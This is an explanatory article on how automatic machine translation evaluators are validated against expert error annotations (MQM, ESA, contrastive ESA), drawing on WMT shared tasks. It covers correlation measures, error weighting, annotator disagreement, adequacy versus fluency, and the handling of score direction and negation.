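# Validating automatic evaluators against expert error annotation: correlation measures, score negation, and judging with or without references

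## What it means to validate an automatic evaluator

An automatic evaluator scores a text, or marks the errors in it, without a person reading it. Some evaluators are formulas that count the words a text shares with a reference text. Others are neural networks trained on past human ratings, or general-purpose language models prompted to give a score (LLM judges). Developers use them because experts are slow and expensive, and a single project may need millions of scores. Validating an evaluator means measuring how closely its scores follow those of human experts on the same texts.

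Methods for validating automatic evaluators are most developed in machine translation. Experts mark each error in a translation and its severity, a formula turns these marks into a score, and researchers compare that score with the evaluator's. Most of the data and methods come from the shared tasks of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where many teams run their evaluators on the same translations and the organisers compare the results with human judgements.

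### Three translations and two evaluators

In this invented example, three systems translate the German sentence *Der Zug nach Bremen fährt heute nicht von Gleis 4, sondern von Gleis 7 ab* ("The train to Bremen leaves from platform 7 today, not from platform 4"). An expert marks the errors, and two evaluators, P and Q, score each translation from 0 to 100. The expert uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which each error gets a span, a category and a severity. Here a minor error carries a penalty of 1 point and a major error 5.

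| System | Translation | Expert's marks | Expert score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The train to Bremen departs from platform 7 today, not platform 4. | none | 0 | 88 | 95 |
| B | Today the train for Bremen is departing off platform 7 instead of platform 4. | "off" (minor) | −1 | 84 | 95 |
| C | The train to Bremen leaves today from platform 4, not from platform 7. | "platform 4, not from platform 7" (major) | −5 | 80 | 20 |

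Which evaluator is better depends on the measure. P puts all three translations in the expert's order, while Q ties A with B and so gets only two of the three pairs right. But P scores a flawless translation just 8 points above one that sends passengers to the wrong platform, while Q scores it 75 points above. Q also has the higher Pearson's r, which measures how close two sets of numbers come to lying on a straight line, at 0.98 compared with 0.94 for P.

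I​t depends on what the scores are for. Someone who wants the single best translation should take P, since Q offers only a coin toss between A and B. Someone who wants to stop bad translations from reaching the station's loudspeakers should probably take Q: any cut-off between 20 and 95 catches C, whereas a cut-off for P has to fall between 80 and 84. (One sentence is of course far too little evidence to choose on.)

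### Two tables of scores

The *source* is the text a system translates, and the *output* is the translation it produces. A *reference* is a translation accepted as correct that an evaluator can compare with the output. A *reference-based* evaluator receives a reference, with or without the source. A *reference-free* evaluator receives only the source and the output; in translation, this is also called quality estimation. The *gold score* is the human score researchers use to validate the evaluator. A *segment* is one unit of source text, usually a sentence in older data and a longer passage in recent WMT editions.

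Suppose N systems translate the same M segments. The gold scores form a table with N rows and M columns, where h(i, j) is the gold score of system i on segment j. The evaluator's scores, m(i, j), form a second table of the same shape, and validating the evaluator means comparing the two tables.

At the *segment level*, the comparison is usually made within a column. We check whether the evaluator orders or spaces the N translations of each source passage as the experts do, then average over the M columns. At the *system level*, we first average each row, which gives system i a gold mean of (1/M) Σⱼ h(i, j) and an evaluator mean of (1/M) Σⱼ m(i, j). We then check whether the two sets of N means agree on which system in each pair is better. With 20 systems, there are 190 pairs of systems to check at the system level, and 190 pairs of translations to check for each segment at the segment level.

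Averaging an evaluator's scores over many segments reduces random noise but not constant bias. Suppose system A is truly 2 points better than system B on every segment, and an evaluator adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each score. On one segment, it orders the pair correctly about 56% of the time. Over 400 segments, the standard deviation of the noise in the mean difference falls from about 14 points to 0.7, and the evaluator orders the two means correctly more than 99% of the time. If the evaluator also has a constant bias of 3 points in favour of B's style, its accuracy on single segments falls only to about 47%, but over 400 segments it ranks the wrong system first about 92% of the time, and adding more segments makes the wrong ranking more likely.

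An evaluator can rank much higher at one level than at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluators. With references available, the LLM judge GPT-4.1 was in the top group at the system level (agreement of 0.849) but in the 18th group at the segment level (0.489). YiSi-1, a much older similarity measure, was in the top group for segments (0.558) and the fourth for systems (0.791). A developer who knew only one of these rankings could easily pick the wrong evaluator for their task.

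### Which decisions need which level

Filtering requires a decision about each output separately. WMT (2026) set a task in which the evaluator must identify error-free segments that could be published without a human check. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an evaluator built to sort translations in this way and to clean data. These uses require more than correctly ranking the translations of each source passage, because the same cut-off has to work for every passage.

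In reranking, a system generates several candidate translations of one source and an evaluator picks among them, so only the order of those candidates' scores matters. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, for example, the system keeps the candidate with the best average score when the other candidates serve as references. *PEAR* (Proietti, 2026) tests an evaluator in this role.

A training reward also depends on scores for single outputs, since reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring errors matter more here, because training moves the system towards whatever the evaluator overrates. An evaluator can also supply training labels. Kocmi, Berard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, found that an error detector trained on human labels alone barely beat their baseline, and turned to error marks from a strong LLM judge.

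The standard system-level decision is which system to choose. The candidates may be rival products or, more often in a developer's work, versions of one product. For this reason, Freitag, Rei and colleagues added five versions of the same system to the test reported in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*. In 2025, the WMT organisers themselves used automatic scores to help select the systems whose outputs went into the evaluation task.

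These uses interfere with one another, because once developers have tuned or reranked a system with an evaluator, its score for that system is no longer independent evidence. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that rerank in this way, and that the human ranking will replace the automatic one. The effect can be large. Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level comparison on a selection of systems to account for those that had been optimised for the evaluators' scores. The agreement of COMET-22, a trained evaluator, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of chrF, a character-overlap measure, barely changed (0.789 to 0.786).

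### Kinds of evaluator

The oldest evaluators still in wide use count overlap with a reference. BLEU measures the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short; chrF uses character sequences instead. If the reference for the Bremen sentence is "The train to Bremen leaves today from platform 7, not from platform 4," it contains all 13 words of translation C and 11 of its 12 pairs of neighbouring words, although C swaps the platforms. It contains only 8 of the 14 words of translation B, which has one clumsy preposition.

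Metrics based on embedding similarity do not require the output to use the same words as the reference. BERTScore represents each word in context as a vector (an embedding), matches words in the output to words in the reference by vector similarity, and computes precision and recall from the matches. YiSi-1 works similarly, with more weight on rarer words, and neither metric is trained on human ratings.

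Trained regression models learn from human ratings to predict a score. COMET-22 was trained on ratings from earlier WMT editions and predicts a human score from the source, the output and the reference. CometKiwi, a related model, does not use the reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, a much larger model of this type. It is based on Google's open language model Gemma 3, with an output layer that produces a number instead of text, and was trained on past WMT data.

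Error-marking models list the errors in an output, and a formula can compute a score from that list. xCOMET tags the error spans, and GEMBA-MQM prompts a general-purpose language model to list errors in the MQM style. WMT (2026) computes a score from such lists by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a single list of errors to derive the spans, a score, and the label "error-free" when the list is empty.

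LLM judges need only a prompt, with no training on ratings. For the 2025 task, the WMT organisers prompted 12 language models with the same template, which had no worked examples. Garland and Berger ask their model only for a score, without errors or a justification. By contrast, *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, has small open models produce a score, MQM error marks, suggested corrections and a fully corrected translation in a single pass. The families overlap, since GEMBA-MQM is both an LLM judge and an error-marking evaluator.

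### The WMT tasks

WMT has run a shared task on evaluators (the "metrics task") since 2008, but the type of human judgement they are compared with has changed. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of sign language benchmarks that reuses WMT's judgements from 2011 to 2024, divides them into three periods. Up to 2016, annotators ranked translations against one another. From 2017 to 2019, the rankings came from direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation one overall score. From 2020, the labels are MQM.

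The move to MQM came from a concern that the human ratings used to validate automatic evaluators had become less accurate than the evaluators themselves. An earlier study by Freitag and colleagues took expert MQM scores as the truth and found that some automatic evaluators already came closer to them than WMT's own direct-assessment ratings did. If that is right, validating against those ratings can penalize an evaluator for being correct. For the 2021 task, Freitag and colleagues therefore collected MQM annotations from 23 professional translators for English–German and Chinese–English, and from a single experienced annotator for English–Russian. The two kinds of human score disagreed badly. In English–German and Chinese–English, direct assessment ranked human translations below many machine systems, whereas the MQM annotators ranked most of the human translations at the top. The case for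 MQM is somewhat circular because it rests partly on the belief that professional translators were better than the machines of 2021, but that belief seems safe enough.

Quality estimation had its own WMT task until 2025, when the organisers merged it with the metrics task. The merged task covered 16 language pairs and included predicting scores, error spans and corrections. Use of full MQM had already declined by then, and it supplied the gold scores for only two of the pairs. The other 14 used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark error spans with a severity and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) still describes MQM as the established ground truth for the task, which is truer of the research literature than of the latest WMT editions.

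The 2026 edition, held in Budapest in October, took all its gold scores from a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators judge several translations at once. WMT listed 21 language pairs, dropped the correction task and added detection of error-free segments. References were optional, and the organisers planned to make them by correcting machine output or by generating and selecting them automatically. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists the findings paper as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

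LLM judges now led at both the segment and system levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces official results for the eight priority language pairs, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 for segments and 0.924 for systems, against 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF. Comparing these numbers with those of 2025 would not show how much the judges improved, because the organisers also changed the segment-level statistic, the annotation method and the languages. In Tencent's table, gemba-poly, an LLM judge that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, is behind chrF at both levels, although Tencent's summary describes all LLM-based evaluators as clearly ahead of the conventional ones.

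### Why translation

Some of translation's lead comes from the task itself. The source text determines most of what a correct translation has to contain, so an expert can point to a span and call it an error. Two good answers to an open question may have almost nothing in common, and it is much less clear what counts as an error in either.

The rest of the work is organisational. In WMT's translation task, many systems already translate the same passages and people judge the results, so the evaluation task gets full tables of scores at little extra cost. Companies have also paid for expert annotation, as Google and Unbabel did in 2021. A public code repository, mt-metrics-eval, holds past years' scores and the tools for analysing them. Neighbouring fields can copy the procedure fairly directly. For example, the Speech Translation Metrics track at IWSLT, the main conference on spoken language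 translation, validates evaluators at the same two levels.

Even with these advantages, experts disagree with each other. Freitag and colleagues found relatively low agreement between MQM annotators on TED talk transcripts, although many system rankings stayed much the same.

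## Turning expert error annotation into a gold standard

The choice of texts and systems to annotate, how experts mark errors, and how the scoring formula weights those errors can each change which evaluator looks best.

### From marked errors to a score

MQM grew out of two EU research projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. It offers a long list of error types, from which users choose the ones that suit the task. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set out the version that later WMT evaluation tasks built on. Its annotators were professional translators who were native speakers of the target language and had used MQM before. They read each whole document in order, with each source segment beside its translation, and could go back to change earlier marks. A translation that looked odd on its own but worked in the document did not count as an error.

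Annotators highlight errors as narrowly as possible, so two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors. If the same stretch of text has several errors, they record only the most severe. They highlight omissions in the source. They mark at most five errors per segment, which keeps long segments from dominating the results. If the text is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they mark the whole segment as a single "non-translation" error.

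The main categories are accuracy (mistranslations, omissions, additions, untranslated text), fluency (including grammar, spelling and punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. Annotators judge severity separately. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it sits in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error, but it wouldn't mislead them. A neutral level covers personal preferences. Many MQM schemes have a "critical" level above major, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on what the translation is for.

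| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over the annotators. The length of a span makes no difference.

To find the weight for major errors, Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 (the MQM standard recommends 10). For each value, they resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. The weight was therefore chosen for how well it ranked a particular set of systems, without asking readers how much worse they find a major error. Minor punctuation errors have such a low weight because software can easily fix them, and they should matter only when two systems are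 otherwise equal. A missing comma still gets a weight of 5 if its absence changes the meaning, as it would in "Let's eat, grandma".

WMT (2025) kept these weights but set no lower limit, so a segment with six major errors gets −30. A bad translation of a long passage can therefore score lower than an untranslated segment, which gets a fixed −25.

### What changed when experts replaced the crowd

Freitag and colleagues re-annotated WMT 2020 translations of 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments. Each segment had ten translations, including three by humans for English–German and two for Chinese–English. Six professionals worked on each language pair, with three annotating each segment, and each annotator assigned a document annotated all ten translations of it. This produced more than 100,000 annotations.

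The WMT ratings compared with MQM came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. Quality control left fewer than one rating per segment on average. The Chinese–English raters compared the output with a reference instead of the source.

Using MQM as the gold standard greatly changed the ranking of automatic evaluators. In Chinese–English, BLEU, chrF and similar overlap baselines had an average system-level Kendall's τ (a rank correlation between −1 and 1) of 0.514 against the WMT ratings, well above the average of 0.309 for all evaluators. Against MQM, the baselines' average fell to 0.343, while the average for all evaluators rose to 0.443. A developer who trusted the WMT ratings would have had good reason to keep using overlap metrics, which was probably a mistake.

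The details of such a ranking are fragile, though. Without the human translations, there were only seven English–German systems and eight Chinese–English systems, and the Chinese–English correlations were not statistically significant on average. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the average τ against MQM dropped from 0.637 to 0.123 for English–German and from 0.443 to 0.159 for Chinese–English. MQM ranked the human translations clearly first, and most evaluators did not.

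Much of this change seems to come from who did the judging rather than from the error marking. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals give each translation a single rating from 0 to 6. These ratings ranked the systems much as MQM did, with every human translation ahead of every machine. On single segments, the ratings and MQM scores agreed much less (τ of about 0.5). Simple ratings from professionals might therefore be enough for ranking systems, while validation at the segment level depends more on the protocol.

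### Error Span Annotation

MQM experts can cost twice as much as translators without MQM training, and for some languages there are none to hire. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper protocol, ESA, in which annotators mark errors without assigning error categories and then choose the score themselves. The guidelines describe what scores of 0, 33, 66 and 100 mean. Because annotators have just marked the errors, they can take them into account when scoring.

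Letting the annotator choose the score also solves the problem that MQM penalties add up with length. If a passage with two major errors is repeated, its MQM score falls from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse. The problem matters more now that WMT segments are often whole paragraphs.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from WMT 2023, produced by 12 systems and one human. Two groups of annotators used ESA, and a third group, all experienced in MQM, used MQM. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both protocols ordered 74 of the 78 system pairs the same way as WMT's own MQM annotations of the same translations.

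The evidence on agreement is more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports higher agreement for ESA than for MQM, both between annotators and for the same annotator over time. When the same annotators repeated the work two months later, their old and new scores agreed more for ESA by Pearson's r (0.40, against 0.19 for MQM) but more for MQM by Kendall's τ (0.21, against 0.15 for ESA). Between different annotators, ESA had higher agreement on both measures. However, the two ESA groups used the same interface, while the new MQM annotations were compared with WMT's, which were made in a different tool with the documents in a different order.

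Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA and MQM by replacing part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM, but they marked the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM. ESA annotators can lower a score without marking anything, which makes ESA a better source of gold scores than of gold spans.

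### Contrastive ESA

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) set out the protocol that WMT26 used in *Contrastive ESA*. They expected showing translations side by side to help because annotators have to take in the source only once and, after finding a mistake in one translation, know what to look for in the others. The score now moves in steps of 5, and the guidelines describe five score bands. A translation in the 65–80 band, for example, needs light proofreading.

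Professional translators scored translations of 97 English–Japanese segments, each translated by nine systems and a human, with one to four translations on screen at a time. With one translation, a segment took 77.8 seconds on average, and two annotators' scores for the same translation were 20 points apart. With three, the time fell to 53.7 seconds and the gap to 17 points. Both figures were higher with four than with three. WMT (2026) therefore showed its annotators three translations at a time.

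The saving over ordinary ESA is probably smaller than these times suggest. The condition with one translation also used the new guidelines and scale, and in a smaller trial these alone made annotators about 11% slower than with ordinary ESA, though agreement also improved. If the same was true in the main test, the saving is about a quarter rather than the 31% that Zouhar and colleagues report.

Annotators marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that comparing translations helps annotators notice errors. Perhaps they became more selective, or skimmed. The difference matters little for the scores, but it is a reason for caution when using the marked spans as a gold standard.

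Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether the other translations on the screen affect a translation's score. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered the score by about half a point on average, and random grouping spreads this effect over all the systems. The layout can still change the ranking somewhat, as the human translation came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

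### How the weights decide the order

Suppose one translation of a museum notice gives the wrong closing time, a major error, and another is accurate but has four or five clumsy phrases, each a minor error. Which translation ranks higher depends on the weights given to major and minor errors.

| Weights (major, minor) | One major error | Four minor errors | Five minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM standard (10, 1) | −10 | −4 | −5 |
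| MQM at WMT (5, 1) | −5 | −4 | −5 |
| Fitted to ESA scores (4.8, 1) | −4.8 | −4 | −5 |
| WMT26 conversion (10, 2.5) | 90 | 90 | 87.5 |

With MQM's weights, the notice with the wrong closing time scores −5, which is worse than the −4 for the one with four clumsy phrases. With the WMT26 conversion, both score 90. If the second notice had a fifth clumsy phrase, the two would tie under MQM, but the one with the wrong closing time would score higher under the WMT26 conversion. Only the ratio of the weights matters here, because a major error outweighs n minor ones if its weight is more than n times as large.

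Kocmi and colleagues derived the ratio of 4.8 from ESA annotations, in which each annotator gives both error marks and a score. They looked for the error weights whose totals correlate best with the scores, and in the best fit a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This is reassuring for MQM, since Freitag and colleagues had arrived at 5 by a different method, based on the stability of system rankings. However, the fit comes from a single language pair. It also describes an average, and some annotators and texts will be far from it.

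WMT applies the WMT26 conversion only to evaluators' error lists, not to the gold standard. An evaluator could therefore mark exactly the same errors as the annotator and still give the same score to two translations that the annotator scored differently. Such a disagreement comes from the conversion and is not evidence of how well the evaluator finds errors.

Punctuation is the most extreme case. In MQM, fifty minor punctuation errors carry the same penalty as one major error. The WMT26 conversion ignores error categories, so only four minor punctuation errors equal a major one. This would matter in practice if evaluators marked punctuation as often as the MQM annotators of the 2020 English–German data, in which punctuation made up about 20% of all errors.

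### Noise in the marks

Experts differ in how strict they are. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the strictest of the six annotators gave an average penalty of 2.45 and the most lenient 1.69. For Chinese–English, the averages ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. These gaps are larger than those between many of the systems. If a strict annotator judges one system and a lenient one judges another, the difference in scores may reflect the annotators more than the translations. Freitag and colleagues recommend using the same segments for every system and, where possible, having the same person annotate all translations of a segment.

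Annotators also differ in what they notice. The MQM annotators in the ESA experiment marked 0.53 errors per segment, whereas WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 in the same translations. The two groups ranked the systems almost identically, but their gold scores for single segments would have been very different, and their gold spans would have differed even more.

Agreement also varies widely between languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected two annotations of each segment and measured agreement by giving all the annotators of a language pair one shared set of segments. The average Pearson's r between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for translation into Chinese and 0.28 for translation into Japanese, where the annotators were professional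 translators or linguists with evaluation experience.

Careful annotators can still have a low correlation with each other, because Pearson's r falls when all the translations are about equally good or equally bad. Even the best Maasai system averaged only 11.5 out of 100. The very high Arabic figure comes from just three people, who may have shared habits as well as good judgement. An evaluator's agreement with the gold scores means little unless we know how well the annotators agree with each other.

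### Marking the errors a second time

One remedy is to have someone review the marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MQM Re-Annotation* on news translations from WMT 2023. They used 247 Chinese–English segments with 16 systems and 8 annotators, and 100 English–German segments with 13 systems and 10 annotators. Three annotators marked each document independently. Then one of them reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. Annotators also reviewed marks from two automatic evaluators, GEMBA-MQM and a version of AutoMQM, a language model that Google trained to mark errors. They did not know where any of the marks came from.

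| Source of the first marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 81% / 83% | 11% / 10% | 30% / 41% |
| Another annotator | 62% / 67% | 25% / 21% | 59% / 55% |
| An automatic evaluator | 48% / 48% | 29% / 25% | 174% / 202% |

The first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second is for English–German, both as shares of the number of original marks. The remaining marks are ones that annotators changed. Even when reviewing their own work, annotators added far more error marks than they deleted, so the main weakness of a first pass seems to be missed errors.

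Reviewing also increased agreement between annotators. With single annotations, two annotators agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another about 53% of the time in Chinese–English and 57% in English–German. When both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%. No annotator had worked on both sides of a comparison, so the gain doesn't come only from annotators copying each other's marks. The gain is modest for roughly twice the work, but probably worth it for a test set that many people will use for years.

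Starting from automatic marks takes less human work, because a person still makes only one pass. Riley and colleagues found that this too brought annotators closer to the reviewed human annotations, and took slightly less time than starting from nothing. They also inserted false major-error marks in one document per language pair to see whether annotators would trust the marks too much. Annotators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one person left 79%. If an evaluator supplied the first marks, some of its mistakes will therefore survive in the gold standard and count as correct when it is tested. A gold standard built this way should not be used to judge that evaluator or closely related ones.

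### Which texts to annotate

Experts can annotate only a small part of what systems translate, and the choice of that part affects the result. From simulations with their MQM data, Freitag and colleagues estimated that matching the full-data system ranking closely (an expected τ of 0.9) takes 951 annotated segments per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. For a fixed budget, annotating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents worked better than annotating longer passages from fewer documents.

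The WMT25 organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, selected texts in two rounds. They first used a model that predicts from the source alone how hard a text is to translate, and kept the hardest documents in news, speech and social media. They then gave human annotators only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, measured by the average chrF between pairs of translations.

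Choosing hard texts on which systems diverge is a sensible way to rank the systems, because near-identical translations provide little evidence about which is better. But gold scores from these texts are less suited to validating an evaluator that filters ordinary company emails, which are mostly easy to translate. A cut-off that works well on the hard texts may be badly off on the easy ones.

Using chrF also tends to leave out segments where a small difference in wording makes a large difference in meaning, because two translations that differ only in having "platform 4" or "platform 7" get a very high chrF. Such differences may be rare among strong systems, but a filter has to catch them.

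### Adequacy and fluency

A single gold score also combines different kinds of error. *Adequacy* is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, and *fluency* is how grammatical and natural it is. Suppose system A averages 1.0 penalty points for adequacy errors and 0.6 for fluency errors, and system B averages 1.8 and 0.2. A ranks higher because its total penalty is 1.6 and B's is 2.0. An evaluator that measured only fluency, and did so perfectly, would prefer B, and the validation would count this as a mistake.

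Such conflicts are common. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, split the MQM errors from five WMT test sets into adequacy and fluency errors and ranked the systems on each. The two rankings disagreed on 26–33% of system pairs. On average, the ranking by total MQM score matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76%. Validating against total MQM therefore favours evaluators that are good at detecting errors of meaning.

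Severities and weights are part of the reason. In the English–German data from 2020, annotators called 24% of accuracy errors major but only 2% of fluency errors. Accuracy errors made up 42% of all errors and 62% of the machine systems' penalty points, while fluency errors made up 34% of errors and about 13% of the points. Most people would probably accept this weighting, since a wrong closing time does more harm than a clumsy phrase.

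The other part depends on which systems happen to be in the test. If they differ a lot in adequacy and hardly at all in fluency, adequacy will decide the ranking whatever the weights. Shayegh and colleagues tried to separate this effect with the F-statistic, which divides the variation between systems by the variation within each system. Multiplying all the adequacy penalties by a constant leaves it unchanged, so in principle the weights drop out. It averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, which suggests that the choice of systems does favour adequacy. (The separation is not perfect, since giving major errors five times the weight of minor ones is not the same as multiplying everything by a constant.)

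They also constructed artificial sets of systems to control how much the systems differed in fluency and in adequacy. In a set built to vary in fluency, the total MQM score agreed with the fluency ranking on 82% of pairs and with the adequacy ranking on only 62%. The same MQM formula would now have favored evaluators that measure fluency over those that measure adequacy.

A developer with MQM annotations can check for this by computing separate gold scores for adequacy and fluency and validating the evaluator against each. With ESA annotations, someone would first have to sort the marked errors into categories.

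## Aligning the direction and scale of scores

In MQM, annotators' penalties add up, so a lower total is better. In ESA, a higher score is better. Automatic evaluators differ in the same way, and published tables often mix the two kinds. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro translate the same texts by ordinary decoding and by minimum Bayes risk decoding, with MetricX choosing among 128 candidates. They then scored both sets of translations with several evaluators, including these four:

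| Evaluator | Better scores are | Ordinary decoding | Chosen with MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | lower | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | higher | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| chrF | higher | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| TER | lower | 63.4 | 75.7 |

Two scores rose and two fell, but only one change in each direction was an improvement. MetricX predicts an MQM penalty from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Lower is also better for TER (translation edit rate), which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length.

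Human scores also vary in direction. Kovacs and colleagues record MQM as a number from 0 to 25, where lower is better, whereas WMT's 2025 rules subtract penalties from zero, so higher is better. A translation with one major error may therefore score 5 in one file and −5 in another, both in a column called "MQM".

### What negation does to a correlation

*Score negation* means multiplying a lower-is-better score by −1 so that higher means better. (It has nothing to do with the word "not" in a sentence.) Its effect on Pearson's r follows from the formula:

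r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here hᵢ and mᵢ are the gold score and the evaluator's score for item i, and h̄ and m̄ are their means. If we replace every mᵢ with −mᵢ, every deviation mᵢ − m̄ changes sign, and so does the numerator. The denominator stays the same because it uses only squared deviations. The correlation therefore changes sign but keeps its size.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Negation turns rank k out of N into rank N + 1 − k, which again reverses the sign of every deviation from the mean. Kendall's τ is based on the number of pairs the evaluator orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, and negation swaps the two numbers. In the Bremen example, evaluator P had a Pearson's r of 0.94 with the expert scores 0, −1 and −5. If the file had contained the penalties 0, 1 and 5, r would have been −0.94, and τ would have been −1 instead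 of 1.

Some statistics, such as pairwise accuracy, are never negative, so their sign can't show that the scores were reversed. If there are no ties, an evaluator that orders 80% of pairs correctly gets 20% after a reversal. If the statistic allows for ties, the reversed evaluator may look weak rather than reversed.

### Setting the direction first

The safest rule is to negate every lower-is-better score as soon as the data are loaded. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) does this for evaluators such as MetricX and TER, and measures how often an evaluator scores a translation higher with a deliberately damaged reference than with the clean one. For MetricX-24 this happened in 7% of cases on average, the best result among the evaluators that use a reference. Without negation, the figure would have been about 93%, and MetricX-24 would have looked like the worst of them by far.

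The direction of the scores should come from the documentation, but it is also worth testing. A developer can take ten translations in which the experts found no errors and pair each with a translation of an unrelated sentence. If higher scores mean better translations, the evaluator should score the error-free translation higher in nearly every pair. The gold scores need a separate check, for instance that error-free translations have the highest scores in the file. The correlation alone is not enough to confirm the direction, because r is also positive without negation when both the evaluator and the gold scores count errors. Negating only the evaluator's scores would then give the two sets of scores opposite directions.

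WMT offered participants a similar safeguard in 2025. Before the human annotation was finished, its leaderboard showed how well each team's scores correlated with stand-in gold scores from simple automatic evaluators. The organisers warned that an exceptionally weak correlation might mean an error in the team's file. Developers can run the same kind of check by correlating a new evaluator's scores with chrF scores. This should catch scores that run in the wrong direction, and probably rows in the wrong order, but it is poor evidence of the evaluator's quality because chrF is often wrong.

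Sometimes a table full of negative correlations is perfectly correct. Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues (2020), in *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality*, compared ordinary translation systems with "online" ones, which start translating before they have the whole sentence. For each language direction, two professional translators marked errors in the translations of 200 segments, and the researchers correlated automatic scores with the number of errors. These are the results for one of the online systems:

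| Evaluator | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| TER | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| METEOR | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| BERTScore | −0.61 | −0.38 |

The gold score here is an error count, so a good evaluator whose scores rise with quality should correlate negatively with it. A reader who looks for the highest number will choose TER, although BERTScore has the strongest correlation for German–English. The mixed signs also make the written conclusions harder to check. Elbayad and colleagues call TER a better indicator of quality than the overlap metrics BLEU and METEOR for online systems. This is narrowly true for German–English, but TER has the weakest correlation of the four metrics for English–German.

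### The trouble with absolute correlations

One way to avoid thinking about direction is to report the absolute correlation, |r|. WMT did this for several years, although its organisers had earlier been more careful. Callison-Burch's 2009 email about sentence-level results, *WMT09 shared evaluation task results*, mentions reversing the scores of error metrics such as TER. *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2013) also aligned the direction of all the scores and kept the signs of the correlations.

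Keeping the sign of each correlation revealed a problem with ACTA, an evaluator that checks the translation of connectives such as "since" and "while". Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking of systems was 0.81 for English–French but −0.53 for English–German, an average of 0.14. Averaging the absolute values would have given 0.67 and hidden the negative correlation for English–German.

By 2017, the rules of WMT's *metrics task* specified the absolute value of Pearson's r at the system level. WMT kept this rule in 2018 and announced it again in the 2020 call for participation, but the organisers dropped it before publishing the 2020 results. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* that absolute values can hide evaluators that actually rank systems backwards. They negated the scores of error metrics, then reported r with its sign.

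In their results for Inuktitut–English, removing outliers (systems far better or worse than the rest) left nine systems. The reference-free evaluator OpenKiwi-BERT had an r of −0.671, while the highest positive correlation was 0.661, for COMET-QE. Under the old rule, OpenKiwi-BERT would have come first despite having the most negative correlation. With only nine systems, chance may explain much of that negative correlation, but it still shouldn't count in the evaluator's favour.

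TER had an r of −0.213 for English–Chinese, even after Mathur and colleagues had reversed its scores, while BLEU had 0.928. A likely cause is that Chinese has no spaces between words and the TER settings did not split Chinese text, so TER may have treated a whole clause as one word. Negating TER again would make the correlation positive without fixing the underlying problem. If a correlation is still negative once the score directions are aligned, it is a result that needs explaining.

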